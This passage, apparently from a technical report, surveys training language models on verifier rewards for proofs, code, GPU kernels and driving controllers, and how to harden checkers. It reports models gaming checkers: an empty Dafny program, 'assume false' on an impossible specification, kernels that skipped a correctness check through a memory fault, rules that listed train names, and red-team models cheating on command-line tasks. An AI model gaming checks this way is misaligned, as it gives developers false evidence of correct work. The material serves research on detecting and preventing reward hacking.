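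Adding the probe as another invariant would have been misleading. When the verifier checks that an invariant holds after a pass through the loop, it assumes that the invariant held before the pass, so the probe would help to prove itself. When the team tried both methods, programs with meaningless invariants passed most probes inserted as invariants, but only about a third as many inserted as assertions. The team also discards probes that the verifier can prove without hints. This removes about two thirds of the probes on the Dafny tasks and leaves most of those tasks with none.

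### Keeping the specification intact

The integrity audit, which looks for altered specifications and assumed results, can overrule the verifier. With its penalties included, the full score is

*s* = Ω − 1.0 (if the specification changed) − 3.0 (if the proof relies on a forbidden assumption) + 2.0 (if the verifier accepts the program and the audit finds neither fault)

| Submission | Possible scores | Example |
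|---|---|---|
| Complete proof of the original specification | 2 to 3 | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| Honest partial proof | 0 to 1 | 0.77 |
| Proof of an altered specification | −1 to 0 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| No submission at all | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Result assumed instead of proved | −2 or lower | 1 − 3 = −2 |

A model that alters the specification can score no higher than the worst attempt that leaves it unchanged. Submitting nothing carries a penalty because most early attempts score close to zero, and a model could otherwise learn to stop submitting programs.

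The audit parses the specification in the submitted program and compares it with the original clause by clause, ignoring layout and the order of independent clauses. Deleting P3 from the array search would fail the audit, and so would adding a precondition that the array must be empty, which would make the search trivial. The model may add assertions inside the method because the verifier has to prove them.

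The other half of the audit checks for instructions that make the verifier accept a statement without proof, such as Dafny's `assume`. It allows any that the task's author wrote. The check uses a list for each language, so it can miss tricks that aren't on the list.

Both kinds of shortcut appear in the published episodes. In one episode, the model submitted an essentially empty program. Dafny accepted it because there was nothing left to prove, but the audit found that the specification was missing, and the program scored −0.6. On the next turn, the model restored the program, added one invariant and scored 3.0.

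Another task had an impossible specification. It required a whole number whose square lies strictly between any two given numbers more than 2 apart, but no such square exists between 4 and 8. The model's reasoning included this fact, and its program then used `assume false`. Any claim can be proved from a false assumption, so Dafny reported success. A reward based only on that verdict would have been the maximum. The audit lowered it to −3 because the submission had also changed the specification. The model's reasoning on the next turn discussed whether a differently worded assumption would be accepted.

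Early in training, between 10% and 45% of submissions failed the audit, depending on the model. For the largest model, the rate fell to almost zero on the Dafny tasks and to 0.4% in code generation with Nagini. The team reports no run without the audit, so the results don't show how much cheating it prevented. Some of the early failures may have been careless copying rather than attempts to weaken the task. However, the model in *Re:Form* (2025), which wrote the specifications itself, did exploit the reward by writing weak ones that Dafny accepted trivially.

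### Results on held-out programs

The Dafny tasks come from *DafnyBench* (2024), a collection of 782 programs from public GitHub repositories. The Nagini tasks come from SWE-Proof, a benchmark based on bug reports from real Python projects. The team trained Qwen models of five sizes and tested them on tasks kept out of training. The table gives the share of programs that passed both the verifier and the audit:

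| Benchmark | Model size (parameters) | Annotation repair, before → after | Code generation, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DafnyBench* | 1.7 billion | 10.5% → 22.6% | 13.9% → 27.0% |
| *DafnyBench* | 4 billion | 26.6% → 51.6% | 43.4% → 52.5% |
| *DafnyBench* | 8 billion | 38.7% → 53.2% | 43.4% → 53.3% |
| *DafnyBench* | 14 billion | 36.3% → 51.6% | 41.8% → 50.0% |
| *DafnyBench* | 35 billion | 67.4% → 76.7% | 66.1% → 93.5% |
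| SWE-Proof | 35 billion | 3.1% → 68.8% | 56.3% → 100% |

The 35-billion-parameter model belongs to a newer generation than the others, so size alone may not explain its lead. Training it took roughly a week on 32 GPUs. The verifier added little to the training time because it checked attempts while the model was generating others.

In *DafnyBench* code generation, the same model reached only 71.0% with a pass-or-fail reward. Supervised training on the reference solutions left it at 53.2%, below its starting point. Of the 124 held-out tasks, the model solved 116 when trained with the graded reward and 88 with the pass-or-fail reward, a difference too large to attribute to chance. But the pass-or-fail reward also scored both cheating and honest failure as zero, so the comparison tests the whole scoring system and does not isolate the effect of partial credit.

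In annotation repair, the graded reward led by only two tasks out of 129 (76.7% to 75.2%). The hidden probes and the rest of the partial credit apparently made little difference there.

The trained model does better when it has to write the code as well as the proof. One likely reason is that it can choose code that is easy to verify. In one episode it implemented a squaring method as `n * n`, which needs no loop, while a version that adds up odd numbers needed three invariants. The two tasks also use different programs. SWE-Proof's repair task includes only the 257 programs whose reference proofs contain hints, while almost half of its 500 code-generation tasks have reference proofs without hints.

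A second model accounts for part of the success in code generation. The team first trained this model to repair annotations, then stopped training it. During code generation, this proof specialist removes the invariants and other hints from each submission and writes its own. The environment scores both versions and keeps the better result, so a bad suggestion cannot lower the score. In one sorting task, the specialist completed the proof by adding an invariant that every element already placed is no larger than any still to come. A run without the specialist made five submissions on the same task and never completed it.

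With the specialist, the success rate rose from 88.7% to 93.5% on *DafnyBench* (six more tasks) and from 87.5% to 100% on SWE-Proof. The smallest model's specialist was too weak to make a measurable difference.

The SWE-Proof figures need some caution. The paper describes held-out sets of 109 code-generation tasks and 58 repair tasks, but the reported rates of 56.3%, 87.5%, 3.1% and 68.8% do not correspond to whole numbers of tasks in those sets. All four match whole numbers out of 32, which suggests that the team measured them on 32 tasks. If so, a model with a true success rate of 91% would still get a perfect score on them about one time in twenty. The team also used the held-out tasks to pick the best checkpoint, which tends to inflate all the reported rates.

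The skills carried over to other programs. On a set of short Dafny problems not used in training, the success rate for code generation rose from 67.9% to 92.4%. With Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, it rose from 17.2% to 36.6%, although the model had trained only on Dafny. The trained model still struggled with Verus, where 70% of its turns contained no action the environment could carry out.

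Without this training, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, a leading model, scored 97.6% in *DafnyBench* code generation and 95.4% in annotation repair. The training brought a much smaller model close to Opus 4.7 at writing verifiable code, but left the smaller model well behind at completing proofs for code it had not written.

### From a proof to a working patch

People wrote the programs and specifications in *DafnyBench*. Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) had language models write the specifications for *SWE-Proof*. Several of these researchers also worked on the training project. The *SWE-Proof* team started from 500 bug reports, each with a known fix and hidden tests, and showed the models the fixes and tests. They accepted a specification only if the fixed code satisfied it and the faulty code did not. Most small errors deliberately added to the code also had to break the proof, and other language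 models then searched for loopholes.

Each task asks for a small separate program that models the behaviour in question, and Nagini verifies that program rather than the project itself. One report concerned Django, a framework for building websites, which did unnecessary database work when a developer renamed a data model but its table kept the same name. The corresponding program takes the old and new table names, encoded as integers, and returns a list of operations. The list must be empty exactly when the names match.

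A program that ignored all the linked tables and returned one arbitrary operation whenever a name actually changed would also satisfy this specification. According to the specification's comments, the other details are left open on purpose because they do not affect the reported bug. But a proof that a program meets the specification is little evidence that Django renames tables correctly.

Loose specifications are also common in two other Dafny collections. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,910 verified methods from them and found that 85% of the specifications allow more than one output for some input. One method should calculate how many rungs to add to a ladder, but its specification requires only a non-negative number, so a program that always returns 0 passes. The integrity audit would leave such a specification unchanged.

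To see whether proofs go together with working software, the training team also asked the model to fix the actual projects. Each submission now contained a Nagini program with its proof and a patch for the project's code. The project's hidden tests graded the patch. The patch's reward was the share of failing tests it fixed, minus the share of passing tests it broke, plus 3 for a complete fix.

With the specialist's help, the share of held-out issues the model resolved rose from 59.6% (65 of 109) to 72.5% (79 of 109). At the last evaluation, the model also produced 95 complete proofs, so at least 16 issues had a valid proof but a failed patch, compared with at least 18 before this training. The model improved at both proofs and patches, but the gap between them hardly narrowed.

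The gap can arise because the specification leaves out behaviour that the tests check, or because the patch differs from the program that the model proved correct. Ma and colleagues argue that a verified program implies a resolved issue, but only if the patch does the same thing as the program. The training reward doesn't check that the two match, and it can combine the best proof from one submission with the best patch from another. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) removed most of the risk of a mismatch by translating verified Dafny code directly into Rust. Even so, 11.5% of the verified programs on one benchmark and 14.8% on another failed hidden tests. Language models wrote the specifications in that system.

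It is also unclear whether the proofs caused the rise in resolved issues, because the hidden tests rewarded the patches directly during training and the team reports no run trained on tests alone. In a run without the specialist, the share of resolved issues moved between 60.6% and 68.8% with no clear trend. The specialist's help with the proofs may therefore have let the model work more on the patches. But there was only one run of each kind, and each measurement has a standard error of about four percentage points.

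Hidden tests can also be too lenient. Ma and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.8's patches passed them on 85.0% of all 500 issues. That share fell to 58.2% after language-model auditors searched for inputs on which the patches behaved differently from the known fixes.

Good specifications seem to help even when they aren't used for training. When Ma and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 the benchmark's specifications, it resolved between 94.0% and 96.2% of the issues, depending on the verifier. Part of the improvement came from knowing which functions to change, but the specifications added about seven percentage points beyond that. When the model wrote its own specifications, it resolved about 85%, the same as with none.

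## Training that exploits weak specifications and faulty checkers

Reinforcement learning makes rewarded behaviour more common, so a mistake in the reward that affects few outputs at first may affect most of them by the end of training. A wrong program can earn full reward because its specification is too weak or because the checker applies the specification incorrectly. NIST, the US standards agency, draws a similar distinction for tests of AI models, saying that an automatic score has to capture what its designers intended and also resist manipulation. Developers can debug a faulty checker, but to fix a weak specification someone has to decide what else the program must do.

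### Programs that satisfied Dafny but not the task

Max Tan's MIT thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, shows what can happen when specifications are weak. Tan trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on 618 programming problems with Dafny specifications and held out another 265 for validation. The model made eight attempts at each problem. Each attempt received a reward of 1 if Dafny verified it, 0.1 if it only compiled, and 0 otherwise. Attempts that changed the preconditions or postconditions or switched off verification also received 0. This rule is a simpler version of the integrity audit in the Berkeley and Amazon project.

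The run lasted 500 steps and made about 200,000 calls to Dafny. The average reward on the validation problems rose from 0.022 before training to 0.581 after 430 steps. By the end, it had fallen to 0.539 while the reward on the training problems had reached 0.752, a sign of overfitting. Tan describes the improvement as 2.2% to 58.1%, but these are not quite pass rates, because code that compiles but doesn't verify also adds to the average. At the peak, between 53% and 58% of the programs must have verified.

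Tan then read some of the programs. One problem was about packing cowbells into boxes, but its only postcondition required a result of zero or more. The model's program returned 0 for every input, and Dafny correctly verified it. Another problem asked for the remaining area of a farm. Its specification included a helper function that calculated this area, and the model's program called that function. Tan's safeguards did not detect either program because neither altered the specification.

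The cowbell program gives wrong answers, but the farm program always returns the right area, and someone who needed that calculation could use it. The problem in the farm example is the training task, which was meant to give the model practice in working out a solution but already contained the solution.

Tan examined only the five validation problems whose outputs the training program saved at each evaluation. They are enough to prove that the model could earn full reward without solving the intended problem, but not to determine how much of the improvement came from such shortcuts. If the five were a random sample and two contained a shortcut, the true share of problems with shortcuts could be anywhere from about 5% to 85%. The saved programs also became short early in training and then changed little, which is consistent with shortcuts explaining the improvement but does not prove it.

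### Results after filtering

For the next run, Tan expanded the pool to all 2,334 Dafny tasks in the collection that the earlier problems came from. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, rated each task from 0 to 3 on its difficulty, on how faithfully the specification matched the description, and on how much of the solution the specification gave away. Tan removed tasks that were trivial or had unfaithful specifications, but kept those whose specifications gave away only a little of the solution. This left 1,149 tasks.

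The filter kept 29% of the tasks from the source used in the first run, compared with 58% of the tasks from other sources. This is evidence that the first training set was poor, and it covers more tasks than the five inspected problems. However, the filter relied on a language model's ratings, and it removed some tasks just because they were easy.

The process thus relied on a learned grader again. Dafny still computed the reward, but Opus 4.5's ratings determined which tasks the model could earn it on. This is safer than using a learned grader to score outputs during training, because the ratings were complete before training began and the model could not learn to influence them. But the model could still exploit any weak specification that Opus 4.5 missed.

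Rewards were much lower on the filtered tasks. The average reward on held-out tasks rose from 0.003 to 0.247 after 120 steps, then fell to 0.097 by step 150. Training reward also fell, so overfitting doesn't explain the decline. Tan argues that filtering made the reward more faithful but also scarcer, since the model had fewer tasks on which some attempts passed and others failed. The new tasks were also harder and required a different answer format, so the lower scores do not prove that most of the earlier improvement was false.

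The final average could have come entirely from programs that compiled but did not verify, each of which earns 0.1. GRPO may have encouraged this, because a small partial credit has a strong effect when no program in the group verifies.

In a third run, the model had up to four attempts at each task and received Dafny's error messages after each failure. A program that verified on the first attempt earned a reward of 1, and each further attempt reduced the reward by a quarter. Tampering with the specification carried a penalty of 0.5. The share of held-out tasks verified within four attempts rose from 5.4% to 31.1%.

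The thesis's abstract presents this result as an improvement from 9.7% to 31.1%, but the 9.7% is the final average reward from the previous run. That run used a model with 7 billion parameters instead of 30 billion, allowed one attempt instead of four, and gave credit for compiling. The rise from 5.4% better measures what the training achieved. Very little of that rise came from learning to repair failed proofs, since 87 of the 90 logged validation episodes that ended in a verified program succeeded on the first attempt.

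### When most passes are wrong

In Tan's examples, Dafny's verdicts were correct. Other checkers sometimes accept outputs that violate the specification, and even a low rate of false acceptance matters when correct outputs are rare.

Suppose a model gets 1% of its outputs right, and the checker passes 90% of right outputs and 2% of wrong ones. Among 10,000 outputs, 100 are right, and 90 of these pass. Of the 9,900 wrong outputs, 198 pass. Only 90 of the 288 passes, or about 31%, are right. In general, if a share *p* of the outputs is right, and the checker passes a share *t* of right outputs and a share *f* of wrong ones, then

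share of passes that are right = *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

If the model improves until half its outputs are correct, 98% of the outputs that the same checker passes are correct. A checker that looks excellent on a strong model's outputs may therefore be unreliable on a weak model's.

A model can still learn when more than two thirds of the outputs it is rewarded for are wrong, provided the checker's errors are random. The average reward in this example is about 0.029. Right outputs earn 0.9 on average, far above that figure, and wrong outputs earn 0.02, slightly below it, so training makes right outputs more likely overall. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) states more generally that random errors change the speed of learning but not its direction, as long as the checker accepts a larger share of right outputs than of wrong ones.

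The result changes if the errors follow a pattern. Suppose all 198 wrong outputs that pass have the same flaw, such as the missing line in the 0-to-999 counter that 200,000 comparisons failed to expose. Outputs with this flaw pass every time, while right outputs pass only 90% of the time. The flawed outputs are initially twice as common as the right ones, and training reinforces each of them more strongly. As they become more common, the checker's false acceptance rate rises from 2% towards 100%, even though the checker has not changed.

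Accepting every correct output would not solve the problem if the checker still accepted flawed ones, because both would earn the same reward and training would not favor the correct ones. Once nearly every output passed, the outputs within each group would receive the same reward and learning would stop.

### Random errors and consistent ones

Experiments support the claim that models can tolerate some random error. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model on short Python problems with deliberately corrupted test results. In their main experiment, they sometimes reversed every result in a group, turning passes into failures and vice versa. With up to 20% of groups reversed, the final score stayed within one percentage point of the score from training with correct results. It was about two points lower at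 30% and dropped sharply from 40%.

Reversing a whole group reverses all its advantages. At 20% noise, one fifth of the groups push the model in exactly the wrong direction, so 60% of the original push remains on average. Errors within a group did more harm. Reversing each test result independently 10% of the time lowered the final score from 0.884 to 0.852.

These findings have two limits. The validation set had only 90 problems, and the confidence interval at 20% noise allows a loss of almost three points. Plesner and colleagues also drew new random errors each time a problem came up, so the model could never learn to rely on one, whereas a fixed testbench repeats the same errors.

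Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random errors with consistent ones. Their models added and subtracted decimal numbers, a task with an exact answer, and improved from about 20% to 90% when the checker was correct. The researchers then planted one error at a time:

| Planted error | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Moderate random errors | Slower improvement, similar final level |
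| Rejects right answers in a common format | Slower improvement, similar final level |
| Rejects right answers written in English | Longer delay, then improvement |
| Accepts answers close to the right one | Stops improving too early |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Stops improving too early |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Falls almost to zero |

The models could often adapt to false rejections. When the checker rejected all English answers, one model learned to answer in Chinese, and the other learned to confuse the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic. But a model cannot adapt this way if the checker rejects right answers to a task in every form, for instance because the reference design is wrong.

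False acceptances left the models with little to learn from. When answers only had to be close to correct, almost every output earned full reward within about 50 training steps. Engineering checks that allow for measurement error could have the same effect if the tolerance is too wide.

The two trigger words had different effects because the models wrote different things after them. "Certainly" became an ordinary opening to mostly correct working. With "python", the models stopped calculating and wrote code followed by an invented result. Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with "conditional advantage". They score outputs with an exact checker, calculate each output's true advantage, and average it over the outputs that contain a given feature, such as a trigger word. A feature that was already common and had a negative average tended to cause collapse, while one with a positive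 average tended to cause a plateau. Rare features with a negative average usually faded.

The checker's overall error rate did not predict how much it harmed training. In one test, the checker accepted answers within a set distance above or below the right one. A second version accepted errors on only one side, which halved the range. It wrongly accepted fewer answers at the start, but the models trained with it ended up less accurate, probably because the reward pushed all their answers in the same direction.

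### An exact reward with one part damaged

Trigger words only crudely imitate the shortcuts engineers take when writing checkers. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) used more realistic faults. The task was to explain the decisions of access policies, which allow or block a request based on ten features, such as the user's role. These features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can calculate exactly which features determine each decision. The exact reward is highest when an explanation cites those features and no others.

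The researchers damaged one part of this reward at a time, trained a four-billion-parameter model on each version for 150 steps, and scored every output with the exact reward as well. Before training, the model's true score was 0.731. The table shows most of the runs, with two figures where the researchers repeated a run:

| Training reward | Ranking errors before training | Its own score late in training | True score on new policies |
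|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0% | 0.932, 0.887 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Checks only the allow-or-block decision | 50.4% | 1.000 | 0.714 |
| Checks that the cited features are sufficient | 20.8% | 1.000, 0.988 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Checks that no needed feature is missing | 13.2% | 1.000 | 0.692 |
| Misreads each feature 5% of the time | 4.3% | 0.814 | 0.821 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 14.3% | 0.515, 0.346 | 0.678, 0.648 |
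| Uses a policy with one rule missing | 2.3% to 4.2% | 0.619, 0.458 | 0.875, 0.840 |

A ranking error occurs when the damaged reward scores the worse of two explanations higher. The researchers measured these errors on prepared examples before training any model. A reward that checks only the decision does not distinguish good reasons from bad ones, so it ranks explanations no better than chance. During training, it also reached its maximum almost immediately, which left 137 of the 150 steps without any signal.

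Two of the rewards encouraged padding. An explanation that only has to include enough features can always pass by citing nearly all of them. Under the sufficiency reward, the number of cited features rose to between 7.5 and 8.6 out of ten, and explanations received near-perfect scores while their true quality fell. The policy with a missing rule gave wrong scores but did no measurable harm, because it usually still ranked better explanations above worse ones.

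Randomly misreading each feature 15% of the time lowered the true score about as much as padding did. This is consistent with the Python results, because with ten features to misread, a 15% error rate for each affects about 80% of outputs. The noisy reward also gave low scores, which would have warned a developer, whereas the padding rewards indicated success.

Arunkumar and colleagues estimate that rewards which overrate outputs did 2.3 times as much damage as rewards which underrate them, after adjusting for ranking errors and for the number of steps with a usable signal. The estimate is uncertain, with an interval from 1.7 to 7.3. In ten replications with other software and settings, the sufficiency reward always ended below the exact one, though three of the differences were within the margin of error. The loss was between 0.02 and 0.10, compared with 0.22 in the original experiment,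 and the researchers could not explain why it was smaller. The evidence is therefore much stronger for the direction of the effect than for its size.

Models have also found gaps in checkers that nobody planted. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave language models descriptions of trains, some going east and some west, and asked for a general rule, such as "trains carrying red cars go east". Checkers commonly test whether such a rule gives the right direction for every train in the task. Some models listed the eastbound trains by name, which passes this test but gives no way to predict the direction of any other train. The checker did not enforce the instruction that the rule be general.

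To detect answers that listed train names instead of stating a rule, the researchers renamed all the trains and tested the same answer again, since only a real rule would still work. OpenAI's GPT-5 models and the open model Olmo 3, all trained with RLVR, produced such lists, but GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral, which had no such training, never did. Of 498 shortcuts, 458 appeared in the harder half of the difficulty levels. One smaller GPT-5 model produced none at its lowest reasoning setting, 32 at the medium setting and 84 at the highest.

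These models differ in many ways besides RLVR, so the comparison alone doesn't show what caused the shortcuts. Helff and colleagues therefore trained two copies of one model, changing only the checker. The gap between the reward and the score under new names kept growing when the ordinary check supplied the reward, but stayed near zero when the renaming check did. This is good evidence that the checker caused the shortcuts, though only for one type of puzzle.

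### How rules and learned graders err

In tests by Huang and colleagues, rule-based mathematics checkers rejected a larger share of correct answers as the questions became more varied. They accepted 86% of correct answers on average, but only 78% on a harder collection and 47% on general science questions. They also rejected a larger share of correct answers from stronger models, which solve more complicated problems. On the science questions, having a language model review the rejected answers improved the trained model's score by 3.6 points, a larger gain than in mathematics.

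The figure of more than 99% right among accepted answers comes from a strong model's outputs. If 80% of those outputs were right, the rules could still accept up to about 3.5% of wrong answers. With a model that is right only 1% of the time, four out of five answers accepted by such a checker could be wrong.

Training improved Huang and colleagues' grader on prepared examples, where it recognized 62% of the right answers that the rules had missed, up from 49%. But the model trained with this grader learned to fool it, and its best score was 55.6, compared with 57.3 for the model trained with the untrained grader. After about 450 rounds, the model's reward rose sharply while its score in an independent assessment by GPT-4o fell.

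Graders that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, even some large ones, were often easy to mislead. One grader that gives only a verdict resisted almost all the attacks, and its scores stayed close to GPT-4o's throughout training.

Other evidence suggests that some learned graders are good enough. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) found that strong graders matter most when answers are hard to compare by rule, and that either type of grader works for plain numbers. Plesner and colleagues replaced their Python tests with language models that predicted whether the code would pass. Training with a 30-billion-parameter grader reached a peak score of 0.871, close to the 0.900 achieved with real tests, but a four-billion-parameter grader led to only 0.704. In the access-policy study, a language model that identified the cited features did no measurable harm. The last two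 studies tried each grader only once.

The mathematical results should not be applied directly to engineering. A mathematics checker usually compares one final answer with one known value, so it seldom accepts a wrong answer. A testbench checks only a sample of the behaviour of a circuit that may have billions of states. The simulation used by Zhu and colleagues missed about a third of the subtle errors inserted into circuits. In such cases fixed rules consistently accept faulty designs, and consistent false acceptances do the most harm in training.

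### Fast GPU code that skipped its test

In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that writes kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors (GPUs). Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025) reported in *The AI CUDA Engineer* that some kernels ran up to 381 times as fast as the standard versions, and they released about 30,000 kernels as a verified dataset.

Outsiders could not reproduce the claimed speeds. One user examined some of the kernels and found that the system had avoided the correctness check, according to the newsletter Import AI (2025). Within days, the company acknowledged that the system had exploited a memory fault in the evaluation code, in a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025).

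This was a search in which language models wrote many versions of each kernel, and the system kept and developed the ones that scored best. The models' parameters never changed, so selection by a faulty checker was enough to produce the exploits. Training could have spread the exploits further, because the company had suggested that others train models on the dataset.

The company's follow-up paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025), describes kernels that passed the checks of KernelBench, a Stanford University benchmark, with false speed-ups of 50 to 120 times. It notes that KernelBench tested each task on only one input configuration, and it introduces a replacement that tests kernels under more varied conditions.

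*KernelBench v0.1*, from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, describes both weak requirements and checker faults in KernelBench. Some programs produced correct results by calling an existing library, and the check did not require new GPU code, which the benchmark was meant to test. Other programs did no work at all and passed because of how the checker reused memory. The first problem calls for an additional requirement, and the second calls for a repair to the checker.

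### Attacking the checker before training

Developers can look for such faults before a model learns to exploit them. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) uses fuzzing, a software-testing method that feeds a program many unusual inputs. Ray generated misleading outputs whose correct verdicts were known and gave them to pairs of checkers, one with planted bugs and one stricter. The faulty checkers accepted 83% of the wrong mathematics answers, 87% of the wrong requests to software tools and 56% of the wrong programs, while the stricter checkers accepted none.

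Since Ray planted the bugs, these rates are weak evidence about checkers in actual use. The step-by-step repairs are more informative. For mathematics, requiring a clearly marked final answer cut false acceptances from 100 to 28 out of 120, and reading numbers more strictly removed the rest. For programs, rejecting printed text in place of a returned value cut them from 55 to 26 out of 100, and adding hidden tests removed the rest.

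Ray also tested existing open-source checkers. One accepted 10 of the 60 mathematics answers that were wrong by Ray's strict standard. Another accepted none of them, but it could read only 76 of the 100 outputs, while the first could read 90. A third checker, for structured data, rejected all 80 wrong outputs because it could not read any of them. A low false acceptance rate is therefore meaningful only when considered with the share of outputs the checker can process.

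Ray tested a simple search instead of training a language model. Given only the rewards, the search found an exploitable output within four tries in all 200 trials on the faulty mathematics and tool-request checkers. It chose from a fixed set of prepared outputs, which made its task much easier than a model's would be. The result still shows that a search can find a fault without access to the checker's code.

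Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, automate both the attacks and the repairs. They first asked leading models to cheat on 1,860 command-line tasks and found successful exploits for 22% of them. Their defence begins by moving the checker to a separate environment and copying in only the files it needs, so that the model being tested cannot alter the checker directly.

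One language model then reads the checker's code and tries to earn the reward without doing the task. When it succeeds, another proposes a repair. The system accepts the repair only if a review finds that it preserves the task, known honest solutions still pass, and a model starting afresh can still solve the task. The cycle then repeats with the repaired checker. The researchers used the relatively weak GPT-5.6-Luna for this work and tested the result on 102 tasks against stronger models:

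| Attacking model | Attacks without the checker's code, before → after | Attacks with the checker's code, before → after | Honest attempts that pass, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 43.5% → 7.8% | 82.4% → 49.3% | 90.5% → 92.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.9% → 12.1% | 99.3% → 63.1% | 93.1% → 91.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2% → 8.2% | 83.3% → 40.2% | 80.7% → 79.1% |

Separating the checker provided much of the protection against models that could not read its code, but almost none against Opus 5 when it could. Repeated rounds of attack and repair also worked better than collecting attacks first and repairing once. With a single round and no acceptance tests, Opus 5 succeeded in 72.5% of attacks when it could read the code, and its honest pass rate fell to 83.0%.

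Opus 5 still defeated the hardened checkers in most attempts when it had their code. A model in training normally doesn't have the code, but it gets feedback on thousands of attempts, so the lower attack rates may understate the risk. The researchers did not train a model against the hardened checkers, and they used a language model to decide which successes counted as cheating.

An exact checker that is too slow to run on every output can still help if developers use it some of the time. Egashira and colleagues alternated between their faulty checkers and an exact one. Using the exact checker at every tenth step overcame most of the plateaus, but preventing a collapse required using it at every second step. In most cases the models kept the habit that the faulty checker rewarded and learned to combine it with correct work. The experiment covered only arithmetic, but a hardware project might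 similarly simulate most batches and run equivalence checks on the others.

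## Driving controllers scored by a model checker

In October 2023, about a year before RLVR got its name, Yang, Bhatt and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin trained a language model on the verdicts of a model checker (*Fine-Tuning Language Models Using Formal Methods Feedback*). They asked Llama 2, an open model with seven billion parameters, for instructions on tasks such as turning right at a traffic light. They turned each answer into a controller, which picks the car's next action from what the car observes, and used the model checker to count how many traffic rules the controller obeyed.

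### From written steps to an automaton

A model checker can't process English, so the team converted each answer into a finite automaton, a diagram with a fixed number of states joined by arrows. Each arrow gives the condition for moving to the next state and the action to take.

The language model first rewrites its steps in a fixed vocabulary of ten observations, such as "car from left", and four actions: stop, turn left, turn right and go straight. The GLM2FSA algorithm then creates one state for each step, treating each verb phrase as an action unless a keyword such as "if" or "wait" marks it as a condition. Yang, Gaglione and colleagues (2022) introduced the algorithm in *Automaton-Based Representations of Task Knowledge from Generative Language Models*.

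People supply the model of the road scene. Each state is a set of observations that are true at the same time, and arrows show which states can follow which. Ten yes-or-no observations have 1,024 possible combinations, but the model includes only those that can occur in the scene.

The model checker, NuSMV, works on the product of the two automata. Each state of the product pairs a scene with a step of the controller, for example "green light, no cars" with "step 3". The scene can change each time the controller advances. NuSMV searches all the paths from every possible scene. If a path breaks a rule, NuSMV returns it as a counterexample.

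### Traffic rules in temporal logic

The team wrote 15 traffic rules in temporal logic, which adds statements about time to ordinary logic. "Always *p*", written □*p*, means that *p* is true now and at every later moment. "Eventually *p*", written ◇*p*, means that *p* is true now or at some later moment. The first rule is

□(pedestrian → ◇stop)

The rule requires that whenever there is a pedestrian, the car stops then or later. Because "eventually" has no deadline, a car that drives past the pedestrian and stops at the next junction also satisfies the rule. *ScenicRules*, a benchmark for self-driving systems (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026), uses a logic whose operators have time intervals, so a rule could require the car to stop within two seconds.

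Nine of the 15 rules are safety properties and six are liveness properties. A safety property states that something bad never happens, for example that the car never turns right while another car is coming from the left. Any violation happens at a definite moment, and nothing the car does afterwards can undo it. A liveness property states that something good eventually happens. No finite stretch of driving can violate it, because the good event could still happen later, but a model checker can refute it by finding a loop that the system could repeat forever without the good event.

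### Turning right at the traffic light

Before training, Llama 2 gave five steps for the right turn: watch the light, move forward if it is green, look left for traffic, check for pedestrians on the right if there is no traffic, and turn if it is safe.

NuSMV found a path on which this goes wrong. The controller detects no car on the left and moves on to the pedestrian check. The light then turns red and a car arrives from the left, but the controller doesn't check the left again and turns in front of it. Yang and colleagues argue that a human reviewer would have been unlikely to catch this case.

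However, the translation was partly at fault. The original last step was to turn "if it is safe", which a human driver would take to include checking for approaching cars. When translated into the fixed vocabulary, the step became "turn right if there is no pedestrian at right".

After training, the model gave three steps: observe the light, check for a car from the left and a pedestrian on the right, and turn if neither is there. The last step now checks both conditions at the moment of turning, and the controller satisfies all 15 rules. But the turn no longer depends on the light, so the controller turns right on red whenever the way is clear, and the steps don't include a stop first. Most of the United States allows a right turn on red only after a full stop, and most of Europe forbids it unless a sign or signal permits it.

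### From rule counts to preference pairs

The team sampled several answers to each task and compared them two at a time, preferring the one that satisfied more rules. Four answers that satisfy 14, 12, 12 and 9 rules give five preferences, because the two that satisfy 12 tie. The team then trained the model on about 3,000 such pairs using DPO, the method that *QiMeng-SALV* used for circuits. DPO uses only the order within a pair, so 14 against 12 counts the same as 14 against 9. Because the set of pairs was fixed, the model had less opportunity to find loopholes than it would with RLVR.

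The share of the 15 rules satisfied rose from about 60% to above 90%, or from nine rules to about 14. It rose on both training and held-out tasks.

The team also ran controllers in CARLA, a driving simulator, and tested the recorded drives against the first five rules. All five held more often after training. The team tested only the object detector on real street photographs, where it was about as accurate as on simulated images. The team concludes that the controllers would keep their formal guarantee on real roads. But equal accuracy only means that the detector misses pedestrians about equally often in both settings, and the proof depends on it never missing one.

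*LAD-VF* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2025), by several of the same researchers, used the method as a baseline. The method satisfied 97.8% of the driving rules. In the robot tests, it scored 90% on an outdoor robot but, without retraining, only 63% on an indoor delivery robot and 75% on a robot arm. The paper's alternative leaves the model unchanged and has a language model revise the prompt after failed checks. It scored 90% on the outdoor robot, 88% on the indoor robot and 85% on the arm, though the tests used only 20 tasks each, and the paper lists just two rules for the indoor robot and one for the arm.

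### A car that never moves

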